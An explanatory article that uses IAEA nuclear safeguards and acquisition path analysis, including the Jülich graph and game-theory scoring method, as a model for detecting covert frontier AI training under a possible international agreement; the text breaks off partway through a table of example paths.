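# IAEA acquisition path analysis as a model for mapping routes to covert AI training

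## Nuclear safeguards and the problem of undeclared AI training

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out checks, called safeguards, on whether states keep their nuclear material and facilities out of weapons programmes. IAEA staff plan these checks using acquisition path analysis. They list the technically plausible sequences of steps, or acquisition paths, by which a given state could obtain nuclear material usable in a weapon, then use the list to decide what to watch and how closely. Researchers who study possible international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar planning problem. If governments agreed to limit the training of the most powerful AI models, a state could still try to train one in secret, and inspectors would need a way to decide where to look.

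No inspectorate can watch everything. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, an average of fewer than sixteen per state, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. In its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the IAEA therefore acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible. It instead offers "credible assurance" that states are keeping their word, and the credibility of that assurance depends a good deal on where inspectors go.

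### What the IAEA verifies

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires each to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The standard form, the comprehensive safeguards agreement, covers all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful nuclear activities, on its territory or under its control anywhere. The state declares its material and facilities, and the IAEA must then verify that the declaration is both correct and complete.

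Inspectors verify that a state's declaration is correct largely by checking accounts. Plant operators record the material that enters and leaves, and inspectors compare those records with their own measurements and samples. They rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody moved anything between visits. Completeness is harder to verify because inspectors have to satisfy themselves that the state declared everything, and an undeclared activity has no accounts to check.

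Other kinds of agreement cover less. India, Israel and Pakistan have item-specific agreements, which apply only to the material and facilities named in each agreement. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have voluntary offer agreements. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) explain in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* that these agreements let each government choose which facilities to open to the IAEA and later withdraw them.

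An additional protocol is a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the model text in 1997. A protocol does not change the agreement's scope, but it gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The state reports on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, as well as on related research that involves no nuclear material and on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors gain short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site. They may also collect environmental samples, which can carry traces of nuclear work, outside the locations the state declared.

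The extra access changes what the IAEA is prepared to conclude. For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, it concludes only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If a protocol is also in force, the IAEA may, after a long evaluation, draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had a safeguards agreement in force in mid-2025, and 138 of them had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. In a June statement to the Board, the EU (2026) cited the results for 2025, when the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and had not finished evaluating 63. Nearly half of the states that have accepted the fullest inspections therefore still had no finding on undeclared activity.

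### Iraq and the turn to the state as a whole

The comprehensive agreements required the IAEA to check completeness from the start, but for about twenty years it worked mainly on correctness. According to Carlson and colleagues, safeguards planners assumed that a state determined to make a bomb would have hidden plants, but expected those plants to exchange material with declared ones, so that a discrepancy at a declared facility would reveal the scheme. They also knew that a state might build a wholly separate programme, but they had no remedy for that. The methods of the time gave inspectors no signs to look for, and governments would not tolerate an international police force roaming their territory. The planners supposed that if another government's intelligence service found something, it would tell the IAEA.

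The IAEA put this outlook into practice through the Safeguards Criteria, a set of rules it developed in the late 1980s. For each type of facility, the criteria set how often inspectors came and what they checked. The inspections were meant to detect the removal of one significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the making of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. The time allowed for detection ranged from one month for separated plutonium to a year for natural uranium. The criteria were based on the assumption that any state might already have everything else it needed for a bomb. Two states with the same kind of reactor therefore got much the same inspections, even if one had a large nuclear research establishment and the other had none.

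Iraq had been a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year, where they saw two research reactors, a small fuel fabrication laboratory and a storage facility. Those areas took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). Journalists had speculated for years about the rest, but the IAEA had no hard information.

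After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave the IAEA wide access throughout Iraq, but Iraq's declaration of 27 April 1991 still left out most of what mattered. An IAEA text of April 1992, republished by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists the omissions, including uranium enrichment plants at Al Tarmiya and Al Sharqat and a weapons development site at Al Atheer. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay (1992) estimated that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that its equipment and personnel cost perhaps $5–10 billion from 1981 to 1991. They estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

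Inspectors could have accounted for every gram of nuclear material at Tuwaitha without learning anything about Al Tarmiya, because the IAEA had no procedure for finding a programme without obvious links to declared facilities. The IAEA had the legal authority to request special inspections of undeclared sites, but it did not know which sites to ask for.

The Board responded between 1991 and 1993 by asking for verification of completeness as well as correctness, and in 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, the reform effort that produced the additional protocol. Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019), in *IAEA Safeguards*, call this the last major evolution of the system. It also gave the IAEA far more information about each country, so the agency could fit inspections to the country and rely less on a standard schedule for each type of facility. The IAEA, in *The Conceptualization and Development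 of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), dates the first individual plans to 2001, although the old criteria, with adjustments, still determined most of what happened at declared facilities. The term "State-level concept" first appeared in the IAEA's safeguards report for 2004. It means planning safeguards around a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, and the IAEA uses acquisition path analysis to turn that general idea into particular things to look for.

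### What an AI agreement would have to verify

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of stored numbers. Developers train a model by having computers process enormous amounts of text, images or other examples and gradually adjust the numbers until the model performs well. Frontier training aims to produce the most capable models of the day. It runs on AI chips, which are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A developer normally installs thousands of them in a data centre, a building with enough electricity, cooling and internal networking for the chips to work as one machine. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single H100 chip from the US company Nvidia.

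In AI, "compute" means both computing power and the amount of work that power does. The compute used in a training run is usually measured as the total number of operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A developer can reach the same total with many chips in a few weeks or with fewer chips over a longer time. A compute threshold is a total above which a rule applies, such as a duty to report the training run or a ban on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses such thresholds because the size of a training run can stand in for the risk that the model poses. This measure of risk is rough because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability out of fewer operations.

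States might agree on several kinds of limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) mentions a ceiling on the size or capability of models and a requirement that models reach sufficient scores on safety tests. For a ceiling on training compute, Scher and Thiergart divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to find out where the AI chips are, and they have to establish that nobody is using the known chips for a training run above the threshold. Checking the use of known chips resembles the IAEA's work on correctness. Finding all the chips is the same completeness problem that the IAEA faced, but AI inspectors would face it from the first day, whereas the IAEA had twenty years before it had to. They would be looking for what this field would call undeclared frontier training, which is secret training of a highly capable model that the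 agreement forbids or requires the state to report.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through their supply chain than search for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and hidden data centres may be hard to spot. They also worry about distributed training, which could let a violator split one training run across several modest sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, instead of using one conspicuous site. In the simplest version of their scheme, which is close to what the IAEA already does, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that the chips do not leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes an equivalent of the IAEA's design information verification, which checks the design of a facility, to make sure that nobody builds a data centre with hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

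Even very good evidence about known sites would not show whether a country was training AI elsewhere. For instance, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are secure devices that would work alongside AI chips and could produce trustworthy records of what the chips did. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that these devices can reveal nothing about data centres that lack them. Inspections at Tuwaitha had much the same limitation, because they did not cover Al Tarmiya.

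Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their work as an answer to how the United States and China could check on each other. The nuclear precedent is weaker here than it looks, because both countries have only voluntary offer agreements with the IAEA and neither has had to place all its nuclear material under safeguards. An AI agreement that let each side choose which sites to open to inspection would be of little use against secret training.

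No international agreement that limits frontier training appears to be in force as of December 2026. In July, 29 countries signed a treaty to set up an intergovernmental body in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*), but creating such a body does not itself limit training. In *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and research organisation, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations in September for pacing and coordination, and pressed for practical solutions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI developers agree among themselves on common capability limits. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, published on 2 December, Fauchet (2026) objected that such promises reward whoever ignores them, and asked who would monitor compliance with a global agreement.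 An analysis of routes around an AI agreement must therefore first assume the agreement's terms.

### Why layers can fail together

Proposals for verifying AI agreements usually combine several verification layers, so that a violator who defeats one still has to get past the rest. A layer is a set of similar measures, such as inspections, sensors or checks of records, that should provide evidence of compliance on its own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers. Some rely on the AI chips themselves or on equipment around them, and others rely on people who might report a violation.

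That reasoning holds only where the layers can fail separately. Suppose someone with an early flight sets three alarms on one phone. The second and third help if the person sleeps through the first, but no number of alarms on that phone will help if its battery dies overnight. A wind-up clock would add more protection than any of the extra alarms. The battery is a shared dependency, something that several measures need in order to work. A phone battery dies by accident, but a government that wanted to train a model in secret would deliberately look for a shared dependency among the measures meant to detect it.

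The IAEA's safeguards in Iraq had a shared dependency of this kind. Accounts, samples, seals and cameras are different techniques, and one may catch what another misses. But inspectors used them only at sites that Iraq had declared, so any plant Iraq left off its declaration escaped them all.

A list could play the same part in an AI agreement. Scher and Thiergart's scheme locates the chips at a starting date and monitors them from then on, so it needs a baseline inventory, a verified list of the chips that exist when the agreement takes effect. Even excellent cameras and repeated chip counts can miss a stock of older chips that was never listed.

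*Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the more speculative possibility that a state could train a powerful model on thousands of ordinary consumer devices. This would undermine all the layers that work on or around the chips at once, because they all focus on AI chips. The layers that work through people might still work, because such a scattered operation would probably need many accomplices.

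## How the IAEA lists acquisition paths and sets priorities

For each state with a safeguards agreement, the IAEA has a State evaluation group, a team of staff who assess what the agency knows about that state. For most states, the IAEA also has a State-level safeguards approach, an internal document that sets out what inspectors should be able to detect there and how. The evaluation group develops this document in a fixed order. It starts from general aims that follow from the state's agreement and lists the acquisition paths. It then writes technical objectives, each of which is to detect one particular step on a path. Finally, it chooses measures that could serve each objective, such as inspections or checks of satellite images, and schedules them in an annual plan.

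### From general aims to possible paths

The IAEA's general aims, which it calls generic objectives, are the same for every state with the same type of agreement. Under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors should be able to detect the diversion of declared nuclear material, the undeclared production or processing of material at a declared facility, and any undeclared material or activity in the state as a whole. Only the third objective would have covered a plant like Al Tarmiya.

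The IAEA has narrower aims in states with narrower safeguards agreements. In India, Israel and Pakistan, it tries to detect the diversion or misuse of whatever the agreements cover. In the five nuclear-weapon states, it tries to detect the withdrawal of material from selected facilities, except where the agreements allow it. In its 2014 supplementary document, the IAEA explained that for all eight states it uses diversion path analysis, a smaller exercise limited to the facilities and items under safeguards. It therefore has no record of using full acquisition path analysis in the United States or China.

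*Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues, 2014) lists four stages in the IAEA's internal guide to the analysis. Staff first gather what they know about the state's past, present and planned nuclear capabilities. They then identify the technically plausible paths and draw them as a diagram. Next they assess each step, considering the state's technical capabilities and what it might do. Finally they estimate how long the state would need to complete each path. Nakao and colleagues, who worked at the IAEA, also discuss difficulties the groups had faced and propose clearer assessment forms and supporting software.

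The possible steps come from the IAEA's physical model of the nuclear fuel cycle, a technical reference work that describes every known process for turning raw uranium or thorium into weapons-usable material, and the equipment and materials each process needs. In the usual uranium cycle, a conversion plant turns purified ore into the chemical forms that later plants require. An enrichment plant can then raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Other plants make fuel for reactors, where some of the uranium turns into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant can separate that plutonium from the used fuel. A state could make a weapon from highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, so paths can end at either one.

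The model has to include old methods as well as modern ones. At Al Tarmiya, Iraq enriched uranium by electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned for this purpose. Analysts who considered only methods in commercial use would have missed that path.

Analysts then narrow the possibilities based on the state's capabilities. If the state runs a research reactor, they consider how it might misuse that reactor. If it has none, they consider whether it could build one and how long that would take.

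### Capability without intention

Analysts judge whether a state could follow a path, and leave aside whether its government would want to. The IAEA made this explicit in 2013, when it also listed the "State-specific factors" that may shape safeguards in a particular country. There are six:

- the type of agreement and the conclusion that the IAEA has drawn about the state;
- the state's fuel cycle and related capabilities;
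- the technical quality of the state's own system for accounting for nuclear material;
- the IAEA's ability to use certain measures there, such as unannounced inspections;
- the state's cooperation with the IAEA;
- the IAEA's past experience of safeguards in the state.

The IAEA excludes political considerations because it must treat states with the same type of agreement without discrimination, which would be difficult if its staff judged which governments to trust. It uses the permitted factors at different stages. A state's fuel cycle helps determine the paths and the technical objectives, while its cooperation affects how the IAEA plans and carries out its work. Filing reports late may therefore change a state's inspections, but it does not by itself add a path to the state's list.

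Leaving intention out is also practical, because a government can change its mind in a week but needs years to build an enrichment plant. Capability is therefore a more stable basis for a long-term plan. The drawback is that a country with a large civilian nuclear industry will have many short paths even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing.

The analysis also ends once the state has nuclear material in a form suitable for a weapon, so it does not cover designing or building the weapon. In Iraq, it would have included the enrichment plants as steps on a path, but not the weapons development site at Al Atheer.

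### A path through a conversion plant

The IAEA illustrates the method with a state that has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The state secretly takes uranium from the conversion plant and makes it into targets, which are pieces of material designed to be irradiated in a reactor. It puts the targets into the research reactor, where neutrons turn some of the uranium into plutonium, and then reprocesses them to separate the plutonium. Analysts would write one technical objective for each of these four steps, each serving one of the generic objectives.

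| Step | Declared or undeclared site | Technical objective | Generic objective served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take uranium from the conversion plant | Declared | Detect the diversion of declared uranium | Detect diversion of declared material |
| Make the uranium into targets | Undeclared | Detect undeclared target manufacture | Detect undeclared material or activities in the state |
| Irradiate the targets in the research reactor | Declared | Detect misuse of the reactor to irradiate undeclared targets | Detect undeclared production at a declared facility |
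| Reprocess the targets | Undeclared | Detect undeclared reprocessing | Detect undeclared material or activities in the state |

The uranium leaves a declared conversion plant, is made into targets at an undeclared workshop, goes into a declared reactor and is then reprocessed at an undeclared site. Inspectors already visit the plant and the reactor, so they may notice a shortage in the plant's accounts or find material at the reactor that should not be there. To detect either of the other two steps, they would first have to locate the workshop or the reprocessing site.

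Safeguards planners expected this sort of scheme before 1991. A state that mined its own uranium and built a reactor, both in secret, would use neither declared site. Analysts have to list that as a separate path if they think the state could do it.

The choice of measures also depends on where a step happens. The IAEA described a state that has only a nuclear reactor and reprocesses the spent fuel at a hidden installation. To look for the reprocessing, inspectors could take environmental samples at research institutions, and IAEA staff could study information about the state's research. The IAEA could also use complementary access, which under an additional protocol lets inspectors visit places beyond the normal inspection points.

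A year later the IAEA described a variation in which the state reprocesses the fuel in a hot cell at its declared research reactor. A hot cell is a heavily shielded chamber for handling radioactive material by remote control. Since inspectors already know where the hot cell is, they can inspect it and check its design. In the same example, the IAEA would use material accounts and inspections to detect the removal of the spent fuel. It would have to rely on open-source information and, where the state has a protocol, complementary access to detect a later step, the secret conversion of the plutonium into metal somewhere in the state.

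### Ranking the technical objectives

A state with several facilities can have many paths and dozens of steps, and inspectors cannot give all of them equal attention. In the 2013 procedure, analysts rank twice. They first rank the paths by their significance for safeguards, and then rank the technical objectives on each path by how much they contribute to covering it. In 2014 the IAEA gave five considerations for setting the priority of a technical objective:

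- for states with comprehensive agreements, the state's capability to obtain weapons-usable material by a particular path;
- for states with narrower agreements, its capability to divert material or misuse a facility;
- the stage of the fuel cycle, with priority for material that could readily go into a weapon;
- the IAEA's ability to address the objective effectively;
- the number of paths that the objective covers.

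The IAEA attached no weights to these considerations, and they can conflict. For example, secret reprocessing is close to the end of a path and may lie on many paths, but it is harder to detect than a shortage at a declared plant. It is also unclear how the IAEA's ability to detect a step should affect that step's priority. If inspectors have only poor means of detecting it, an analyst might raise its priority to compensate, or lower it because the effort would do more good elsewhere. Some researchers have tried to replace this kind of judgement with numerical scores for paths.

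The number of paths matters because a violator may have to take the same step on several or all of them. An objective that covers such a shared step protects against several schemes at once, so inspectors get more from the same effort.

A small illustration, which is not an IAEA example, shows how the count works. Suppose that the state with the conversion plant and the research reactor also has a nuclear power reactor, and that analysts have listed three paths:

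- Diverted uranium goes into targets, then through the research reactor and a secret reprocessing plant.
- Spent fuel from the power reactor goes to the secret reprocessing plant.
- Diverted uranium goes to a secret enrichment plant.

An analyst then notices a fourth path. The state could mine and convert uranium in secret, make it into targets, and use the research reactor and the reprocessing plant as before. The table shows how many paths each objective covers before and after this discovery.

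| Technical objective | Paths covered, out of three | Paths covered, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Detect undeclared reprocessing | 2 | 3 |
| Detect diversion of uranium from the conversion plant | 2 | 2 |
| Detect undeclared target manufacture | 1 | 2 |
| Detect misuse of the research reactor | 1 | 2 |
| Detect diversion of spent fuel | 1 | 1 |
| Detect undeclared enrichment | 1 | 1 |
| Detect undeclared mining and conversion | 0 | 1 |

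At first, reprocessing and the diversion of uranium tie for first place. After the discovery, reprocessing ranks first alone, although nothing in the state has changed. The count depends on which paths analysts list, so overlooking one can distort the ranking of everything else.

A high count also does not guarantee that inspectors cover every path. In this illustration, inspectors who concentrated on reprocessing and the conversion plant would have some chance of catching all four schemes. But if the secret mine supplied the secret enrichment plant, the state would avoid both steps. Analysts therefore have to check each path individually as well as count how many paths each objective covers.

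### Why the IAEA wants several measures for each objective

Where possible, the State-level approach should include more than one measure for each technical objective. According to the IAEA, this allows flexibility in carrying out the work and makes it possible to compare the cost-effectiveness of different measures. If a camera is expensive to maintain at a remote site, for instance, planners might consider random inspections instead.

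Neither reason requires the measures to fail independently. Inspectors could look for missing uranium at the conversion plant by comparing the operator's ledgers with its reports to the government, or by weighing the drums listed in the ledgers. Planners would have two measures to choose from and could compare their costs. But both measures would miss a drum that the operator never entered in the ledgers, because both rely on the same list of drums. Comparing costs might not reveal this shared dependency, so anyone who wanted to protect against it would have to look for it separately.

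### How priority becomes inspection effort

The IAEA describes its field effort by frequency and intensity. Frequency is how often inspectors do something, such as the number of inspections at a facility each year. Intensity is how much they do on each occasion. A high-priority objective calls for more of one or both. The IAEA also counts headquarters work as verification effort, including reviewing states' reports and open sources. It acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua.

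Before the IAEA adopted State-level approaches, it relied on the Safeguards Criteria, which it wrote in the 1980s using a form of path analysis. Staff worked out how someone could remove material from a given type of facility and how long it would take to turn that material into a form suitable for a weapon. This work produced limits of one month for separated plutonium, three months for the plutonium in spent fuel, and one year for natural uranium. The IAEA calls these limits timeliness goals, and they influenced how often inspectors visited.

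Both forms of plutonium are direct-use material, which can be made into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor, although plutonium in spent fuel must first be separated. Natural uranium is indirect-use material, which must first be enriched or irradiated in a reactor.

The criteria specified the intensity of inspections as a detection probability of 20 per cent (low), 50 per cent (medium) or 90 per cent (high), depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. Analysts often work instead with the non-detection probability, β, which is the chance that a violation goes unnoticed while a given measure is in place. For the three levels, β is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1.

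A simple case shows how much extra work a higher probability can require. Suppose that a store holds 200 sealed containers and that a state would have to empty ten of them to obtain a significant quantity. Inspectors open some containers at random, and they always recognise an empty one. If *n* is the number they open, the chance that they miss all ten empty containers is

β = (200 − *n*)/200 × (199 − *n*)/199 × … × (191 − *n*)/191.

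Each fraction corresponds to one empty container. The first is the chance that the inspectors do not open a given empty container, and each later fraction is the same chance for the next one, given that they have missed all the earlier ones. The inspectors have to open 5 of the 200 containers for a 20 per cent chance of finding at least one empty one, 14 for a 50 per cent chance and 41 for a 90 per cent chance. In this store, the high level therefore takes about eight times as much work as the low one.

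Inspectors can do this calculation because they know how many containers there are. They have no comparable list of places to sample when looking for a hidden reprocessing plant, so any probability of detecting one has to rest much more on judgement.

The IAEA's main criticism of the criteria was that they listed activities for inspectors to carry out but not the technical objectives behind them. Inspectors could complete every listed activity without asking whether the activities together would detect the step that mattered. Under a State-level approach, the evaluation group has to show how its measures serve each objective, and it can replace a measure with an equally effective one.

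The IAEA planned this change cautiously. In 2014 it intended to keep basing its work at declared facilities mainly on activities from the criteria in states without the broader conclusion, even after those states had their own State-level approaches. Legally, an evaluation group can add only measures that the state's agreement or protocol provides for, and comprehensive agreements require the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. The IAEA must also consult the state before it changes how it carries out measures in the field.

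### Coverage goals and the Pathfinder software

Between 2019 and 2023 the IAEA revised the method to make results more consistent across evaluation groups, and it finished the new internal procedure in 2024. This procedure applies to states for which the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion.

Much of the change concerns time estimates. The IAEA reported in 2025 that experts from thirteen countries and the European Commission had helped it define a model undeclared facility, with standard times for processing one significant quantity of material. They also specified the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run such a facility. Evaluation groups can now use the same assumptions when they estimate how long a path would take. They class a path as near term if the state could complete it in two years or less, medium term if in two to five years, and long term if in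 five years or more.

The group then applies a path coverage goal, which sets how likely detection should be along the whole path. Short paths get higher goals, as do paths that involve sensitive material or processes, such as separated plutonium or enrichment. For example, a state that already had highly enriched uranium in a declared store would have a short path with a high goal. A path that began with natural uranium and required the state to build an enrichment plant would probably have a lower one. Every path still has to meet the standard for its kind. This guards against the problem in the four-path illustration, where inspectors could concentrate on the most common steps and leave a less obvious path uncovered.

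To meet the goal for a path, the group sets a performance target for each technical objective on it, and these targets can differ. If inspectors can easily watch a declared reactor but would struggle to detect secret manufacture of irradiation targets, the group can set a higher performance target for the reactor and a lower one for the manufacture. The IAEA instructs staff to consider which effective measures are available and how efficiently inspectors can use them. It has not published the values of these goals or performance targets in its general reports, so outsiders cannot compare them with the old levels of 20, 50 and 90 per cent.

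The IAEA also sets performance targets for undeclared steps. It tries to meet them through complementary access and by collecting and analysing information about the state at headquarters. The targets determine how often staff reassess the state's ability to develop enrichment, reactors and reprocessing. These reassessments matter because a state that masters a new technology may shorten a path from long term to near term without breaking any rule.

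Software called Pathfinder ties these stages together. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) explains that an evaluation group uses it to carry out the path analysis and apply the coverage goals in a standard way, and to assign performance targets to the steps. Pathfinder then calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of the activities needed to meet each target. The group still has to choose among the measures that the state's agreement allows and fit them into a workable plan.

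At that stage, planners try to reduce the number of visits. One inspection can serve several technical objectives, and inspectors can plan their work at one facility around what they do at others nearby. This makes sense for an agency with limited staff, but it can make several objectives depend on the same visit. If a state delays or blocks a visit that serves four objectives, the IAEA loses evidence for all four.

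Once the group has finished, several levels of senior management and a departmental committee review the approach, and then the head of the Department of Safeguards must approve it. According to the IAEA's 2024 report to member states, 135 states with comprehensive agreements had a State-level approach at the end of June that year. They held 97 per cent of the nuclear material under safeguards in all states with comprehensive agreements, measured in significant quantities. Of the 135, 71 had the broader conclusion and 39 had an additional protocol without it. The other 25 had no additional protocol, but they had little or no nuclear material and followed simplified rules. Two nuclear-weapon states also had State-level approaches.

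The IAEA had used the revised procedure for far fewer states, 45 by the end of June 2025, all of them with the broader conclusion. It was still adapting the procedure for the other states with comprehensive agreements, and so had not yet applied it to those where the existence of undeclared activity was most uncertain.

The IAEA reported that the revised procedure gave consistent and reproducible results. The procedure also had to fit within the existing budget. Some inspections shifted from one part of a state's fuel cycle to another, but in almost all of the states the expected number of field visits per year stayed the same or fell. A few states needed a limited increase to meet their performance targets.

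## How paths can be scored with a graph and a game

The IAEA does not publish its coverage goals, so outsiders cannot retrace how its staff decide how much attention a path needs. A group of researchers, most of them at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, has published a method with all its formulas. Clemens Listner, Morton Canty, Irmgard Niemeyer, Arnold Rezniczek and Gotthard Stein began presenting it in 2012. They wanted analysts who start from the same information to reach the same result, so that safeguards could differ from state to state without being discriminatory. The fullest account is *Acquisition Path Analysis Quantified* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2015).

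The Jülich method is a research proposal, and IAEA staff follow a different procedure. According to *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016), the method grew out of a request from the IAEA's Member State Support Programme, through which governments assist the agency's technical work. But *Developing a Tool for Acquisition Path Analysis and Strategy (TAPAS)* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2018) still described it as a proposed approach with prototype software.

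### Drawing the fuel cycle as a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). In the Jülich method, each node is a form of nuclear material, such as natural uranium or irradiated fuel. Each edge is a one-way process that turns one form into another, such as reprocessing, which turns irradiated fuel into separated plutonium. Every path starts at a node named Origin, where the state has nothing yet, and ends at a material usable in a weapon.

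There are four types of edge:

- **Diversion:** the state takes material from a declared facility.
- **Misuse:** it uses a declared facility for undeclared processing.
- **Undeclared import:** it obtains material from abroad without reporting it.
- **Clandestine processing:** it processes material at a hidden facility.

On the graph, the earlier scheme that starts at the conversion plant is a path of four steps: diversion of uranium, clandestine processing to make the targets, misuse of the research reactor, and clandestine processing to separate the plutonium.

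Analysts begin with a general graph derived from the IAEA's physical model and remove what does not apply to the state. If the state has no declared enrichment plant, they delete the edges for misusing one. They never delete the edges for clandestine processing, because any state might build a hidden plant. Two materials can have several edges between them, so the number of paths grows quickly. If a state could carry out each of three steps at either a declared plant or a hidden one, those steps alone create eight paths.

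### Grading the steps and measuring the paths

Experts grade each process for technical difficulty, time and cost. A grade of 0 means that the process is very attractive to the state in that respect, and 3 means very unattractive. The grades describe the process as if there were no inspectors, whose effect enters the calculation later. The weight of an edge is the average of its three grades:

*w* = (difficulty + time + cost) / 3

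The length of path *i*, written *l*ᵢ, is the sum of the weights of its edges. Length includes difficulty and cost as well as time, and a shorter path is more attractive. The following table gives an invented, simplified example with two paths to plutonium.

| Path | Step | Edge type | Difficulty | Time | Cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Take spent fuel from a declared reactor | Diversion | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
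| A | Reprocess it | Clandestine | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | Mine and convert uranium | Clandestine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Make reactor fuel | Clandestine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Irradiate the fuel in a hidden reactor | Clandestine | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | Reprocess it | Clandestine | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Path A has a length of 4 and path B a length of 8.

The first two rows for path B also show a weakness of averaging. A process that was quick and cheap but almost too difficult for the state's engineers would have grades of 3, 0 and 0. These average to 1, the same weight as mining uranium. An analyst might reasonably think a severe technical obstacle should count for more. The path times can also be badly wrong, as the IAEA's experience shows.

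Once the graph is complete, a program lists every path with a depth-first search. It follows edges from Origin until it reaches weapons-usable material or a dead end, goes back to the last junction, and tries the next edge. It then sorts the paths by length. The Jülich group keeps even the long paths because a state might choose an unattractive path if inspectors neglected it.

The method converts each length into the payoff to the state of completing the path undetected:

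*d*ᵢ = *l*₁ / *l*ᵢ

Here *l*₁ is the length of the shortest path, which always has a payoff of 1. Path A therefore has *d* = 1 and path B has *d* = 4/8 = 0.5. Both paths give the state the same plutonium, so B's lower payoff represents the extra trouble of getting it. The method does not establish that a path twice as long is worth exactly half as much to a government, so the ratio is only a convenient assumption.

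### What the state and the inspectorate stand to lose

The final stage of the method uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. Avenhaus and Canty had earlier applied game theory and statistics to the verification of international agreements in *Compliance Quantified*. In the Jülich game, the state chooses to comply or to follow one of the listed paths, and the inspectorate chooses which combination of technical objectives to pursue. The table gives both players' payoffs for each outcome, with the state's first.

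| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | 0, 0 | −*f*, −*e* |
| State follows path *i* | *d*ᵢ, −*c* | −*b*, −*a* |

All the letters are positive numbers. For the state, getting caught is worse than a false accusation, so *b* > *f*. For the inspectorate, a missed violation is worst, then a detected one, then a false alarm, so *c* > *a* > *e*. A detected violation is still a loss for the inspectorate because it would prefer that the state had complied.

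If a violation on path *i* has probability β of going unnoticed, the state's expected payoff from attempting it is

*d*ᵢβ − *b*(1 − β).

Leaving false alarms aside, compliance has a payoff of 0. Cheating therefore does not pay when the expression above is negative, which happens when

β < *b* / (*d*ᵢ + *b*).

If *b* = 1, the state would lose as much by getting caught as it would gain by completing path A. Then β must be below 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, on path A and below 1/(0.5 + 1), or about 0.67, on path B. Inspectors therefore need a detection probability above 50 per cent on path A and above 33 per cent on path B, which needs less because the state has less to gain from it.

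False alarms raise the detection probabilities that inspectors need. A state that complies but faces a false alarm with probability α has an expected payoff of −*f*α, which makes compliance less attractive. If α is 0.1 and *f* is 0.5, inspectors need a detection probability above 52.5 per cent on path A.

### Choosing the penalty

The required detection probabilities depend heavily on *b*, the penalty for being caught, and nobody can look up how severe that would be for a particular government. It might face sanctions or an attack, or very little might happen. Listner and colleagues avoided estimating the penalty by assuming that the most attractive path should meet the IAEA's old standard of 90 per cent detection for the most sensitive facilities. They then solved for *b*, got 1/9, and used it to calculate the detection probability needed on the other paths.

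They tried this on an imaginary state with a large civilian nuclear industry, and the software found 2,060 paths. The table shows five of them. The last column is a further calculation using the same formula with *b* = 1.

| Path | Length | Payoff *d* | Detection needed if *b* = 1/9 | Detection needed if *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import highly enriched uranium | 2.33 | 1.00 | 90% | 50% |
| Divert low-enriched uranium and misuse the declared enrichment plant | 3.00 | 0.78 | 88% | 44% |
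| Divert feed material and enrich it at a hidden plant | 4.33 | 0.54 | 83% | 35% |
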